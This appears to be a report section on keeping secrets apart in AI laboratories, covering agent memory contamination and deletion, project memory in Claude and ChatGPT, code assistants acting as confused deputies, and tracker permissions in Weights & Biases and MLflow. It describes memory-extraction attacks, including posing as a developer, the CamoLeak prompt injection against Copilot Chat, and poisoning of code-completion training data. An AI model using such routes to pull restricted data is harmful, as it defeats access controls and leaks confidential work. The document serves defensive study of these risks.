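Both agents in the experiment ran on GPT-4o. One was EHRAgent, the hospital agent from the extraction experiment described earlier, which stores each question with the code that answered it. Yang and colleagues tested it on two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other agent worked in MURMUR, a simulated Slack workspace, where it had access to the full history of conversations with all users.

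They also tried cleaning each record before the agent saved it. GPT-4o rewrote the record to keep the task, the facts and the useful steps, and to remove personal preferences, local definitions and reporting rules. If GPT-4o couldn't separate the two, the agent saved nothing. The table gives the contamination rate with and without cleaning.

| Type | MIMIC-III (stored code) | eICU (stored code) | Slack (conversation) |
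|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

Cleaning almost solved the problem for conversations, because an instruction removed from the text can't reach the agent any other way. It often failed for stored code. One user asked how much a patient's respiration had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The agent's code subtracted the lowest value from the highest, when it should have compared the first with the last. The cleaning model removed the user's remark but left the code unchanged, and the next user got 26 when the correct answer was −1.

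How much code survives cleaning depends partly on where the instruction appears in it. A rounding rule may be a single function call that a code-editing tool could find and remove, but a counting method can shape the whole program, so there is no single line to delete. Yang and colleagues also suggest that cleaning helped less on MIMIC-III because that database has 17 tables and the agent relied more on old code to navigate them.

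Most of the errors were hard to notice. On eICU, 98% of the failures without cleaning were wrong answers that looked normal. On MIMIC-III, the agent gave no answer in 41% of the failures, which a user would at least notice.

### Wrong answers and leaked secrets

These rates measure errors, not disclosures. A changed answer shows that one person's record influenced another person's result, but not that the second person learned anything confidential. Someone who receives "nonzero" might guess that a colleague had asked for that format, but someone who receives a slightly wrong list of lab tests would have no idea why it was wrong.

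The experiment also made it easy for the record to reach the second user. EHRAgent retrieved four of the five records in its memory for each question, and the researchers deliberately made the questions similar. In a store with thousands of notes, a particular record would be retrieved less often. The sample was also small, with 34 instructions that the researchers wrote by hand and at most three later tasks for each.

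In another respect, the rates may be too low for a laboratory's purposes, because they leave out every case where the old record helped or made no difference. If an agent copies another team's `synthetic_fraction` of 0.35 into a training script and the model improves, nobody looks for an error, even though a finding has passed from one compartment to another.

The cleaning step might not catch the copied value even if it could edit code reliably. Its instructions were to keep content that "remains valid and useful across different users", and a good training setting fits that description. A laboratory would have to give the cleaning model a list of what each compartment protects, and that list would itself be secret.

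Yang and colleagues propose labelling each stored item with its user, task and scope, checking it again before another user's task uses it, or writing new code from a cleaned description. They didn't test any of these. Writing new code would remove instructions hidden in the old program, but the agent would lose a program that someone had already debugged.

### What Chen and colleagues measured

Chen and colleagues, who found planted codes harder to extract from summaries than from original text, also tested what remains after a deletion. Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, hosts a copy of this company paper, and arXiv has the same paper as a preprint, revised in July 2026. The tests used public chat histories and models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, so they don't show how Workday's own products behave.

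The paper uses two measures. Useful recall, which it calls personalization recall, is the share of questions about the user that the agent answers correctly from memory. An answer counts as correct if its meaning is close enough to the expected answer or if it contains all the important words. The adversarial extraction rate is the share of planted codes that the agent repeats exactly when someone tries to get them out:

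extraction rate = codes repeated exactly / codes planted

Each code was a random string such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, so it could not have come from the model's training data. The researchers asked for the code directly, asked more generally what the agent remembered about the user, and posed as a developer who needed a printout of the memory.

They varied three settings:

- Summarising determines what the memory stores: the original text, the key facts or one sentence per session.
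- Retrieval breadth is the number of stored pieces that the software puts into the prompt, which was one, three or six in the main tests.
- The deletion mode determines which copies the software changes when a user asks it to forget something.

Retrieving more pieces of text helped the user as well as the attacker. With the original text, useful recall on Gemma 3 12B rose from 46% with one piece to 66% with six. One-sentence summaries reduced extraction to 2% on GPT-4o-mini, far below the rate for key facts. On Gemma, they reduced it only to 27%, compared with 29% for key facts.

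With longer histories of 19 to 32 sessions per user, the advantage of key facts shrank as the agent retrieved more. Extraction from Gemma rose from 20% when the agent retrieved one piece to 34% when it retrieved many.

Summarising also removed exact strings, such as codes and numbers, more readily than facts that keep their meaning when rephrased. Chen and colleagues found that Gemma's recall of exact strings fell from about 40% with the original text to 32% with one-sentence summaries, while its recall of rephrasable facts stayed at about 44%. A note that mixing in machine-written text improved a model can be rephrased, so the low extraction rates for random codes probably understate how much of the note a summary would keep.

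### Five ways to delete a record

To test deletion, the researchers planted codes in 50 histories, applied one of five deletion modes and tried again to extract the codes. Each percentage in the table is the share of codes they could still recover, with Gemma before the slash and GPT-4o-mini after it.

| Step | What the software does | Memory without summaries | Memory with key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
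| 1. No deletion | Leaves everything in place, for comparison | 79% / 70% | 21% / 20% |
| 2. Original only | Removes the code from the original text but keeps the text's old search vector and the summary | 0% / 0% | 21% / 22% |
| 3. Original and new summary | Also recomputes the vector and writes a new summary from the cleaned text | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 4. Full purge | Removes the code from the original and the summary, recomputes the vectors and drops empty entries | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
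| 5. Redaction | Puts a "redacted" mark in place of the code everywhere and recomputes the vectors | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Deleting only the original note left any codes in its summary as easy to recover as before. Four codes in five could not be recovered after the deletion, but most of these had never made it into the summary. The result was the same for one-sentence summaries on Gemma, where 19% of codes were recoverable both before and after the original was deleted.

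Steps 3 to 5 all worked, so the method mattered less than whether it reached the summary. Redaction also tested whether a model could guess the missing code from the surrounding text, and neither model did. But the code was a random string, which a model has no way to guess. A model might well work out a redacted GPU count if the note still gives the job's length and total computation.

A result of zero in only 50 histories is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether vectors or temporary caches still held anything. Their largest simplification was using random strings as secrets, because software can find every copy of a random string by searching for it.

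A laboratory that wanted to remove the March note about heron-3 could search for the name and for 4,096, but it would miss a summary that only says the cluster's biggest jobs usually run for a month on about half the machines. It could find that summary only if the memory software had recorded which notes each summary came from.

Step 3 also needs the cleaned original text, because the software writes the new summary from it. A laboratory that routinely deletes originals after 90 days may therefore be unable to rewrite a summary. If that summary combines notes from five projects, the laboratory would have to either delete it and lose the lessons from all five, or keep it with the secret still in it.

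### Project memory in Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic and OpenAI already offer assistants that let customers keep a separate memory for each project. Their help pages cover these products but not the agents that do the companies' own research.

When Anthropic introduced memory for business customers in 2025, it said that each project would have a separate memory so that "confidential discussions remain separate from general operations". The default separation has since become weaker. According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a project chat uses the project's memory and the user's general memory from chats outside projects, but can't use memory from other projects. If the user has memory turned on, chats outside projects can also use what Claude saved in the project.

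These rules seem to let a finding reach another project in two steps. First, a chat outside any project draws on the first project's memory and saves the finding to general memory. Then a chat in the second project reads it there. To keep a project fully separate, the user has to turn off "Use account memory" on that project's page.

OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that on Enterprise and Edu plans, chats inside a project and chats outside it can't refer to each other by default. Project chats can still use the user's saved memories, which are not tied to the project. On other plans, including Business, chats inside and outside a project can normally refer to each other. A setting called project-only memory blocks both these references and the use of saved memories. It applies automatically to every shared project, and no one can turn it off, even after the other members have left.

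| | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Default for a private project | Shares memory with chats outside projects | Depends on the plan |
| Full separation | Turn off "Use account memory" in each project | Choose project-only memory in each project; automatic for shared ones |
| Administrator's switch | Turns memory off for the organisation but keeps the entries | Turns memory off for the workspace |
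| After a chat is deleted | Memories made from it stay | Saved memories made from it may stay |
| After a project is deleted | Project memory goes too | Chats and instructions go within 30 days, with legal and security exceptions |

Administrators have less control over keeping projects' memories separate than over memory as a whole. OpenAI has no global setting that restricts every project to project-only memory, so someone has to check each project. In summer 2026, OpenAI announced that an improved memory for ChatGPT Enterprise would turn on by default in eligible workspaces after a trial period unless an administrator opted out.

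An owner of an organisation that uses Claude can turn memory off for everyone, but the existing entries remain, and Claude can use them again if an owner turns memory back on. Until then, members can't see or delete the entries in their settings. The August 2026 version of Anthropic's page on memory said that turning it off permanently deleted all memory in the organisation. An administrator who remembers the old rule could wrongly believe that a finished project's notes have been deleted.

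The switch also doesn't cover some products with their own memory, including Claude Science, and some projects keep using project memory. Owners can't open a member's memories directly, but data exports include them. The audit log records when an owner turns memory on or off, but not when members edit their entries.

Coding agents have a similar mixture of separate and shared notes. According to Anthropic, its coding agent Claude Code writes notes for itself from the user's corrections and also reads instruction files that people write. It keeps separate notes for each working tree, meaning a checked-out copy of a code repository, and Anthropic says it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them into every session. Rules in the user's home folder apply to every project on the machine. In a large repository, Claude Code may also load other teams' instruction files unless someone excludes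 them. Separate memory would therefore not be enough to keep two compartments apart if they work in the same repository.

### What remains after a deletion

Deleting a conversation in either product can leave behind a memory made from it, much as in the second step of Chen and colleagues' test. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to look through archived chats, files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete it.

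If a user turns ChatGPT's memory off, past chats stay in the history, and ChatGPT may create new memories from them when the user turns memory back on. Similarly, when a laboratory empties an agent's memory but keeps its session logs, the memory software may create new memories from those logs if it later processes them.

Deleting a shared ChatGPT project doesn't delete every copy of what was in it. A member who leaves the project can take a copy of their own chats, and files saved separately in the user's library remain after the project is gone. These copies are useful to people who still need their work. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

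Claude users can also archive a finished project. Anthropic's *How can I create and manage projects?* warns that archiving keeps all members, permissions and project knowledge. Some organisations have Claude delete memory entries that nobody has updated within a set time, but this doesn't apply to project memory, which lasts until someone deletes the project. A laboratory that archives its projects would have to remove people and agents from each one separately.

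Replacing the model doesn't clear the memory either. *Learning on the Job*, a 2026 paper on agents that learn from feedback, found that one model's stored experience remained useful to another, in both directions between the models tested. This helps an organisation that upgrades its agents often, but the new agent also inherits any secrets in the notes. If the laboratory has trained a model on the notes, deleting the files won't remove what the model learned.

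### What separate memories cost

The evidence on giving agents a separate memory for each project is mostly indirect. In Qin and colleagues' experiments, agents without their earlier notes mainly lost time. An agent that starts a new project with an empty store would lose time in the same way, but it should lose less than an agent with no memory at all, because it would have its notes back when it returned to the old project.

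*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) suggests that the loss also depends on the model. A strong model kept improving as its stored guidelines increased from none to 191, and solved 16 more tasks with all of them than with none. A weak model did best with about 29 selected guidelines, and did no better with all 199 than with a core of 24. If a laboratory divided such a collection among ten projects, the strong model's performance could therefore suffer more. But the experiment didn't divide guidelines by project, and a laboratory could limit the loss by copying the harmless ones into every store.

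Someone has to decide which notes are harmless. Reviewing 200 short notes might take a day, but a laboratory with thousands of agents would need people to review new notes constantly, or it would have to let a model do it, as HASTE does, and risk sharing a finding.

Keeping each project's memory separate also has drawbacks specific to these products. OpenAI makes ChatGPT Work unavailable in projects with project-only memory, and users can't see a list of what a project remembers. Separation also gives up the convenience that the companies now advertise. In *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (2026), Anthropic presents a single memory for chat and its Cowork agent as a way to avoid explaining the same things twice.

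In return, separate stores make deletion much easier. If a project's notes, summaries and search vectors are all in one store and haven't been merged with another project's, the laboratory can delete the whole store without having to trace which summary came from which note or recognise rephrased secrets.

Deletion works only for information that stayed in the store. If an agent wrote the value 0.35 into the shared training library as a default, it remains in the current code after the note is deleted. Even if someone later changes the default, the library's version history still contains the old value, the date it was set, and the name of the agent or person who set it.

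## Code assistants that can read more than their users

A laboratory could stop a default like that 0.35 from reaching everyone by giving each project its own copy of the training code. But many teams at Google, Meta and OpenAI work in one large repository, which stores the code together with a record of every change.

### Why many teams share one repository

*Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin, 2016) describes Google's repository as a "common source of truth" for tens of thousands of developers. All full-time engineers could see more than 99% of its files. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar repository at Meta with billions of lines of code. OpenAI has "a giant monorepo", according to its former engineer French-Owen, quoted on Willison's blog (2025). French-Owen also writes in *Reflections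 on OpenAI* (2025) that he couldn't tell anyone in detail what he was working on, so shared code can coexist with secrecy.

A common training library saves each team from writing its own data loader and crash recovery, and a fix to the library helps every team. Researchers can search the code to see how others use an unfamiliar function. If a training run worked last week and fails today, they can look through a single change history to see what changed in between. One engineer can also rename a function everywhere, without waiting for each team to update its own copy.

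Google can still restrict access to individual files and log who reads and writes them, according to a student presentation of Potvin's article by MacMaster, Claycomb and colleagues. A laboratory that wants to share code but keep some projects separate can restrict one project's folder and leave the rest open. But the restricted folder has to work with the open code, and the connections between them remain visible.

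### What an agent can see around a closed folder

Suppose a project called kestrel has a folder that another team's agent isn't allowed to open. The agent can still read the surrounding layers of the repository. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Layer | What it can reveal | Entry about kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| Options in the shared library | Techniques that some project needs | `teacher_weight`, off by default |
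| Commit messages, the notes that authors attach to changes | Why someone made a change, and for whom | "Fix padding of teacher outputs for kestrel" |
| Reviewers' names | Which specialists are involved | Two experts on low-precision arithmetic |
| Failing tests | What the hidden code expects | Expected 4-bit weights, found 16-bit |
| Dependency lists | Which outside packages the project uses | A package for 4-bit training |

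A teacher here is a large model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. The agent can infer from the five entries that kestrel is probably training a small model this way and storing its weights in four bits, which would reduce the memory and computing power needed to run it. The agent doesn't know what data the team uses or how heavily the training relies on the teacher. If someone later turns the option on by default for every project, the agent can guess that the technique worked.

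Hiding these entries makes work harder for other teams. An engineer who breaks kestrel's test by changing how the library pads its inputs needs the error message to fix the problem. Reviewers' names are useful too. Bhayani explains in *How Google Manages Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Monorepo* that OWNERS files at Google list the people or groups who must approve changes to a folder, so an author knows whom to ask.

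Some of the traces are easy to remove. A laboratory can ban project names from commit messages and show outsiders only that a test failed. It can also build general connection points into the library so that each project adds its technique from its own folder, which keeps options like `teacher_weight` out of the common code.

### The confused deputy

An assistant can also reveal the contents of the closed folder itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include code assistants among 44 ways algorithmic insights can leak. An assistant that has trained on the whole codebase or can search it may suggest restricted code to someone who has no access to that code.

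To make code searchable, a program reads the repository and builds an index. It usually logs in with a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. The account must be able to read the whole repository to index all of it. If the assistant then uses the same access to answer every user, it can reveal code that a user isn't allowed to read. An agent working for the data group might ask how to pad teacher outputs and receive a passage from kestrel's folder.

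Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold computing time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, kept usage statistics in its own directory, so it had permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing information.

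The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's rights, and no way to specify which to use for a request. Tymshare added a command to switch between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a user who had no token for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

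*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the same failure for AI agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each made up of a user or agent and a resource that it may access. The agent acts as a confused deputy when it opens a resource for which

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R

In these cases, the agent has permission to read something and the user doesn't. A laboratory can test for this with ordinary software, provided that the software can identify which user the agent is acting for.

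That is harder to establish for an agent than for a compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a chain in which a user lets one agent read invoices, that agent passes the job to a second without mentioning the read-only limit, and the second makes a payment. The final service can verify the second agent's login but not what the user allowed. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally don't train models to question whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it. An agent without access to kestrel could therefore ask one that has access.

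Common software for building agents doesn't solve this by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checked by default whether a particular call was allowed with the values the model had filled in. A code assistant built this way might check that a folder name is valid text, but not whether the user may read that folder.

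Mellafe Zuvic's own addition, ScopeGate, checks each call against rules that the operator writes and the model can't change. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that could learn from ScopeGate's refusals. These tests involved payments, where the operator can list the approved accounts in advance. Code search needs a list of permitted folders for every user, and that list changes whenever someone changes projects.

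### Filtering by the user's permissions

The usual remedy is to let the assistant use only what the current user could open without it. OpenAI does this with an internal data analysis assistant, described in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026). More than 3,500 employees use the underlying data platform, which holds 70,000 datasets. Access through the assistant is "strictly pass-through", so people can query only the tables they already have permission to use.

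The assistant also searches Slack, Google Docs and Notion for background such as incidents and internal codenames. The software stores each of these documents with its permissions, and a retrieval service checks access when a question arrives. A code assistant needs the same check, which should happen before the model reads any result, as with stored memories.

The stored permissions must also be current. AuthZed, which sells permission software to OpenAI, describes billions of documents whose permissions change constantly as people join projects and leave teams. If an index updates permissions once a night, someone who leaves a project in the morning can search its code for the rest of the day. An agent that checks permissions only at the start of a task may keep searching even longer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends interrupting agents already at work when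 a permission is withdrawn.

Text derived from restricted code is harder to filter. OpenAI's coding agent Codex reads the company's codebase to describe what popular tables contain, and a daily program combines those descriptions with past queries and employees' notes. Xu and colleagues don't explain whether a description inherits the permissions of the code behind it. Users can also save corrections to a global memory. In one example, the assistant answered a question in 82 seconds with memory but was still working after more than 22 minutes without it. Global memory could also give every user a lesson that someone learned from a restricted table.

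Even a refusal can reveal information. If an agent asks about 4-bit training and the assistant replies that it has no access to kestrel's folder, the agent learns that kestrel has relevant code. The assistant can avoid this by leaving the folder out of its results without comment, but then a researcher with a good reason to request access won't know there is anything to request.

Permission filters also don't control where information goes after a permitted read. In CamoLeak, a 2025 attack that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, researchers used planted instructions to make GitHub Copilot Chat reveal source code and access keys from a victim's private repositories. A filter based on the victim's permissions would have allowed the reads, because the victim had access to those repositories. *DelegateGuard* (2026) therefore places a check outside the model on every upload, email, memory write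 and handover to another agent. A laboratory would need the same check on code changes, because an agent could read kestrel's folder with permission while working for a kestrel researcher, then copy a function from it into the shared library.

### Assistants trained on the company's code

Filtering search results can't protect restricted code that is already in the model's weights. Meta built a code assistant called CodeCompose and made it available to all its developers in 2023. Murali and colleagues took InCoder, a model trained on public code, and trained it further on a few billion lines of Meta's own. They hoped to spread knowledge that was otherwise "confined to a small set of developers", but a laboratory with compartments restricts some of that knowledge deliberately.

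Each test hid part of a file, usually about a line, and the model had to reproduce it from the surrounding code. The table gives the share of exact matches. The adapted method hid code at the points where a developer would want a suggestion and gave the model details such as the file's path.

| Language | Public code only | Meta's code, original method | Meta's code, adapted method |
|---|---|---|---|
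| Python | 23.1% | 35.5% | 48.8% |
| Hack | 14.2% | 37.8% | 57.7% |
| Flow (JavaScript) | 18.6% | 30.8% | 52.2% |
| C++ | 23.4% | 24.2% | 40.0% |

The test files were not in the training data, so these figures don't measure memorised secrets. The model got many lines right because it had learned Meta's conventions or because the surrounding code made them easy to predict. The gain was largest for Hack, a language that Meta developed, and was less than one point for C++ with the original method.

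One developer was pleased that CodeCompose supplied the name of a global variable after they had forgotten both the name and where it was in the code. The model received at most about 2,000 tokens from the file that the developer was editing, so unless the name appeared there, it must have come from training. The developer was presumably entitled to know the name, but the model could not check that and would have offered the same completion to anyone whose code looked similar.

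*Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (2024) describes a later version of Meta's assistant, based on CodeLlama-7B and also trained further on the company's data. The accuracy figures for the two versions don't measure how often either could reproduce passages from its training files. A laboratory would need to know this before letting several compartments share such a model.

A laboratory can leave restricted folders out of the training data. Murali and colleagues already excluded deprecated code and anything unchanged in the past two years, so excluding these folders too would be a small addition. But if the laboratory restricts a folder after the model has trained on it, the laboratory would have to retrain from an earlier copy of the model or stop offering the model outside the project.

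Training a separate assistant for each project would avoid the problem but multiply the computing required. CodeCompose, a model with only 1.3 billion parameters, took four days to train on 128 GPUs, or 512 GPU-days. Repeating that for 300 projects would take 153,600 GPU-days, or about 420 GPUs running for a year. Training one model on the common code and letting it search each project's folder with a permission filter would take less computing.

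Training on shared code also gives anyone who can edit that code some influence over the assistant. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Schuster, Song and colleagues added specially written files to the training data of a code-completion model. The model then suggested insecure code in situations the experimenters had chosen, while its overall accuracy stayed the same. A laboratory that withholds only confidential folders from training would still be exposed to this kind of tampering through its open folders.

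### METR's codenames and secret forks

METR, the evaluation organisation whose redacted assessment of Anthropic appeared earlier, has gone further than closing folders. Developers give it access to unreleased models, and its staff have to keep one developer's information from the others. In February 2026, METR described its routine:

1. When a developer gives METR an unreleased model, METR generates an animal codename for it, such as "playful-panda".
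2. Only the researchers who work on the evaluation can run the model and see its outputs.
3. METR makes a secret fork of its agent and analysis repositories. A fork is a copy that people can change separately from the original, and only those working on the evaluation can open this one.
4. Staff use the codename everywhere, even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. They also refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab".

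METR's agents are public, and its core team can read the ordinary analysis code, so the original repositories hold few secrets. Changes made for a particular model could reveal more. For example, a new limit on prompt length might show how much text an unreleased model can handle. If those changes are kept in a secret fork, colleagues working on other evaluations can't see the new limit or any related commit messages and failing tests.

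METR also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as sensitive names in calendar entries that appear on screens outside meeting rooms. Staff can also leak information by confirming that METR does not have access to something, because people can work out the rest by elimination. METR trains new staff with mock questions and keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

A codename hides what a record is about, but it still links records from different systems, as the job name heron-3 does. A list that matches codenames to projects is also sensitive, and an assistant that searches company documents may find it unless the permission filter covers it.

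Two incidents that METR described in August 2026 show where such separation helps and where it can fail. In the first, attackers stole a key from a researcher's cloud machine and used model credits worth about $600,000. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, and the key worked only for public models. In the second, a bug in a public website exposed a database of unpublished evaluation results to queries. The database was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models, but it mistakenly included some sensitive model data. An outside researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that attackers had used it.

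### What forks would cost a large laboratory

METR can maintain a fork for each evaluation partly because it is small. A laboratory with hundreds of projects would have to keep its forks compatible with a library that changes every day.

The estimate starts from MacMaster and colleagues' figures for Google, which are 25,000 developers, 16,000 manual changes a day and 24,000 automated ones, or 1.6 changes per developer a day. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 developers would make 1,600 changes a day. If 5% of them affect the training library, each fork has to take in 400 changes in a five-day week. The remaining assumptions in the table are guesses.

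| Cost | Assumption | 300 forks | 20 forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 1% of the library's changes conflict with the fork's own, and each conflict takes half an hour | 600 hours a week, or 15 full-time people | 40 hours a week, or 1 person |
| Duplicated fixes | 10 common bugs a month take 3 hours each, and a third of the projects fix them separately | 3,000 hours a month, or 19 people | 200 hours a month, or about 1 person |
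| Lost review | Each project makes 10 changes a week to library code, and the usual reviewers would have caught a serious error in 1 of every 200 | 15 missed errors a week | 1 missed error a week |

The estimate for merging depends heavily on the conflict rate. Maintaining 300 forks would take about 4 people at a rate of 0.25% and 60 at 4%. Google's figures also date from before coding agents, which probably make changes more frequent. Some duplication also happens without forks. French-Owen recalled seeing half a dozen libraries for tasks such as queue management at OpenAI, despite the shared repository.

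Losing the library's usual reviewers may be the most serious of the three drawbacks, because a mistake in the loss function can waste a large training run before anyone notices. The laboratory could give those reviewers access to every fork, but if the same 20 experts review changes for 300 projects, they will see parts of nearly every secret method. Assigning a separate reviewer to each project would preserve the compartments, if the laboratory has enough people who understand the code.

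Agents could do most of the merging, but an agent that maintained all 300 forks would have wider access than any researcher and could compare every project's changes. To avoid this, the laboratory would need a separate agent and memory for each fork. Changes could pass automatically from the common library to a fork, but someone who knows the project's secrets would need to check any fix before it passes from the fork to the library.

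All three costs grow with the number of forks, so a laboratory that creates them only for its 20 most sensitive projects could manage with two or three extra people and would have fewer old copies to clean up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that experimental branches and abandoned repositories may still contain sensitive methods, and a secret fork becomes an abandoned repository if nobody deletes it when the project ends.

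A fork hides only the code, so when kestrel's team starts a training run, the settings and results may still go to a dashboard that other projects can read.

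## Experiment dashboards: Weights & Biases and MLflow

Weights & Biases and MLflow are widely used experiment trackers. Weights & Biases runs as a cloud service or on a customer's own servers, and MLflow is open-source software that an organization can run itself. A large laboratory may have built its own tracker, but it would still have to decide what to record and who can read it.

### What a run leaves on the dashboard

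A researcher adds a few lines to a training script to start a run and send results to the tracker. Weights & Biases then fills in much of the record automatically. The table combines the list of a run page's contents from Weights & Biases' *View a specific run in a project* with the company's notes on how each item gets there.

| Record | How it reaches the dashboard |
|---|---|
| Launch command, author, start time and running time | Automatically |
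| Machine name, operating system and hardware | Automatically |
| Text that the program prints in the terminal | Automatically |
| Processor, memory, network and GPU use | Automatically, every 15 seconds |
| Latest commit (the exact version of the code) | Probably automatically, if the script is in a Git folder |
| Copy of the code and changes not yet committed | Depends on the code-saving setting |
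| Training settings, loss and accuracy curves | The script has to send them |
| Tags and free-text notes | Someone adds them in the script or on the dashboard |
| Examples from the dataset | The script has to send them |

Weights & Biases' own pages are inconsistent about what its tracker records automatically. *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?* says that the tracker collects the commit automatically, but the logging *Overview* lists the commit among the things that need code saving. *How do I log metrics without saving my code?* says that the tracker logs code by default. *Reproducing W&B Runs*, in the engineering handbook of Harvard's Kempner Institute, says that the commit is recorded automatically but that researchers must turn on saving a copy of the code. A laboratory should check a real run before relying on any of these descriptions.

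Logging settings and curves is optional, but a tracker is of little use without them. The Kempner Institute points out that the comparison features are only as useful as the values researchers log, and recommends including the dataset version. An example script from Weights & Biases records the network's architecture and a dataset identifier, adds the note "tweak baseline" and tags the run as a baseline. These details help an agent from another project understand the run as much as they help a colleague six months later.

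Terminal output shown on the dashboard can also include settings that the script never logged separately. Many training programs print their full configuration when they start, and an error message may include file paths and function names from a folder that outsiders can't open.

MLflow has separate commands for sending settings, measurements, tags and models. Software built on it may send less by default. AMD's *Logging and experiment tracking*, for example, describes a training framework that doesn't upload log files or detailed performance measurements to MLflow unless someone turns this on.

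### Teams and restricted projects in Weights & Biases

Runs in Weights & Biases belong to projects, and projects belong to teams. Each project has one of four visibility levels:

- Open: anyone who knows about the project can view it and add runs.
- Public: anyone who knows about it can view it, but only the team can add runs.
- Team: only members of the team can view it or add runs.
- Restricted: only team members who have an invitation can do either.

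Weights & Biases sets project visibility to Team by default, so a new member can read every project in the team that nobody has restricted. According to Weights & Biases' *Team settings*, even members with the View-Only role, which limits what they can change, can see the curves, hardware measurements, files and logs of all the team's experiments and download saved models and datasets.

Restricted projects are much closer to compartments. Weights & Biases offers them on enterprise plans, and its *Introducing W&B Restricted Projects* presents them as a way to apply the need-to-know principle. Team administrators can still join a restricted project without an invitation, so each administrator, possibly an agent, can access every compartment in the team. Changing a project from Restricted to Team gives all members access to it, including the runs from when it was restricted.

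### Whose rights an agent's key carries

An agent needs a key to use the tracker, and the kind of key determines how much the agent can read. A personal key works in every organization its owner belongs to, according to Weights & Biases' *Manage API keys*. An agent using a researcher's personal key can read whatever that researcher can read, including projects unrelated to the agent's task.

A service account's access depends on who creates it. A key for a team service account gives read and write access to all of one team's projects, and a key for an organization service account gives the same access to all teams' projects. Neither type of account can access restricted projects until a project administrator adds it. The company recommends using team accounts where possible, with a separate account for each automated job.

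A laboratory may give an agent a team key and record each run under the name of the person who asked for it. Weights & Biases' *Environment variables* describes a setting for recording that name, but the setting doesn't limit the agent to that person's rights, so the confused deputy problem remains.

Agents may also come across keys that nobody meant to give them. The Kempner Institute's *Weights & Biases* guide explains that logging in from the command line saves the key in a file in the researcher's home folder. An agent running under the researcher's account could probably use that key. AMD's framework passes the key into the container where training runs, so code an agent writes for that container could read old runs as well as log new ones.

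### Access in MLflow

MLflow has no login until an administrator turns it on. A new server accepts connections only from its own machine, so a team has to open it to other machines to share results. If the team does so without turning on the login, anyone who can reach the server can read the data on it.

Turning on MLflow's login doesn't separate projects either. An MLflow experiment is a named group of runs, roughly what Weights & Biases calls a project. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, every user has READ permission on every experiment by default, which covers its runs, the full history of their measurements and the list of their files. The page describes no special account type for software, so an agent has to log in with either a person's account or a user account created for it, and a new account starts with the same READ permission.

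Administrators can grant higher rights on a single experiment. EDIT allows a user to change it, and MANAGE also allows them to delete it and control access. Taking rights away is harder on a server where everyone has READ by default, because leaving out a grant has no effect. MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* describes a DENY permission, available from version 3.17, that can block one experiment for a user who may read all the others. Without DENY, the administrator would have to change the default for all users. DENY can't hide an individual run inside an experiment that a user may read, so a secret run needs its own experiment.

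MLflow can also separate experiments and permissions into workspaces, but this feature is off by default. Members with the standard role can read everything in their workspace, much as team members can in Weights & Biases.

| New account | What it can read before anyone changes a setting |
|---|---|
| Weights & Biases, team member or team service account | All the team's projects except restricted ones |
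| Weights & Biases, organization service account | All teams' projects except restricted ones |
| MLflow without login | Everything on the server, with no account needed |
| MLflow with login | Every experiment |
| MLflow with login and workspaces | Normally nothing, until an administrator adds it to a workspace |

### What kestrel's sweep would reveal

A sweep is a series of runs that differ only in a few settings. Suppose the kestrel team runs a sweep and leaves its project at the default visibility, and an agent working for someone else in the same team looks at the dashboard. It can't open kestrel's code, but it has worked out from traces in the shared library that kestrel probably trains a small four-bit model to imitate a larger teacher.

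The sweep has twelve runs and varies two settings. `teacher_weight` is the share of the training signal that comes from the teacher. `round_start` is when in training the software begins to round the weights to four bits, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. The table gives each run's final loss on unseen text, where lower is better. All the figures are invented.

| `teacher_weight` | `round_start` 0 | `round_start` 0.5 | `round_start` 0.8 |
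|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.41 | 2.36 | 2.39 |
| 0.5 | 2.37 | 2.31 | 2.35 |
| 0.7 | 2.34 | **2.27** (tagged "best") | 2.32 |
| 0.9 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.34 |

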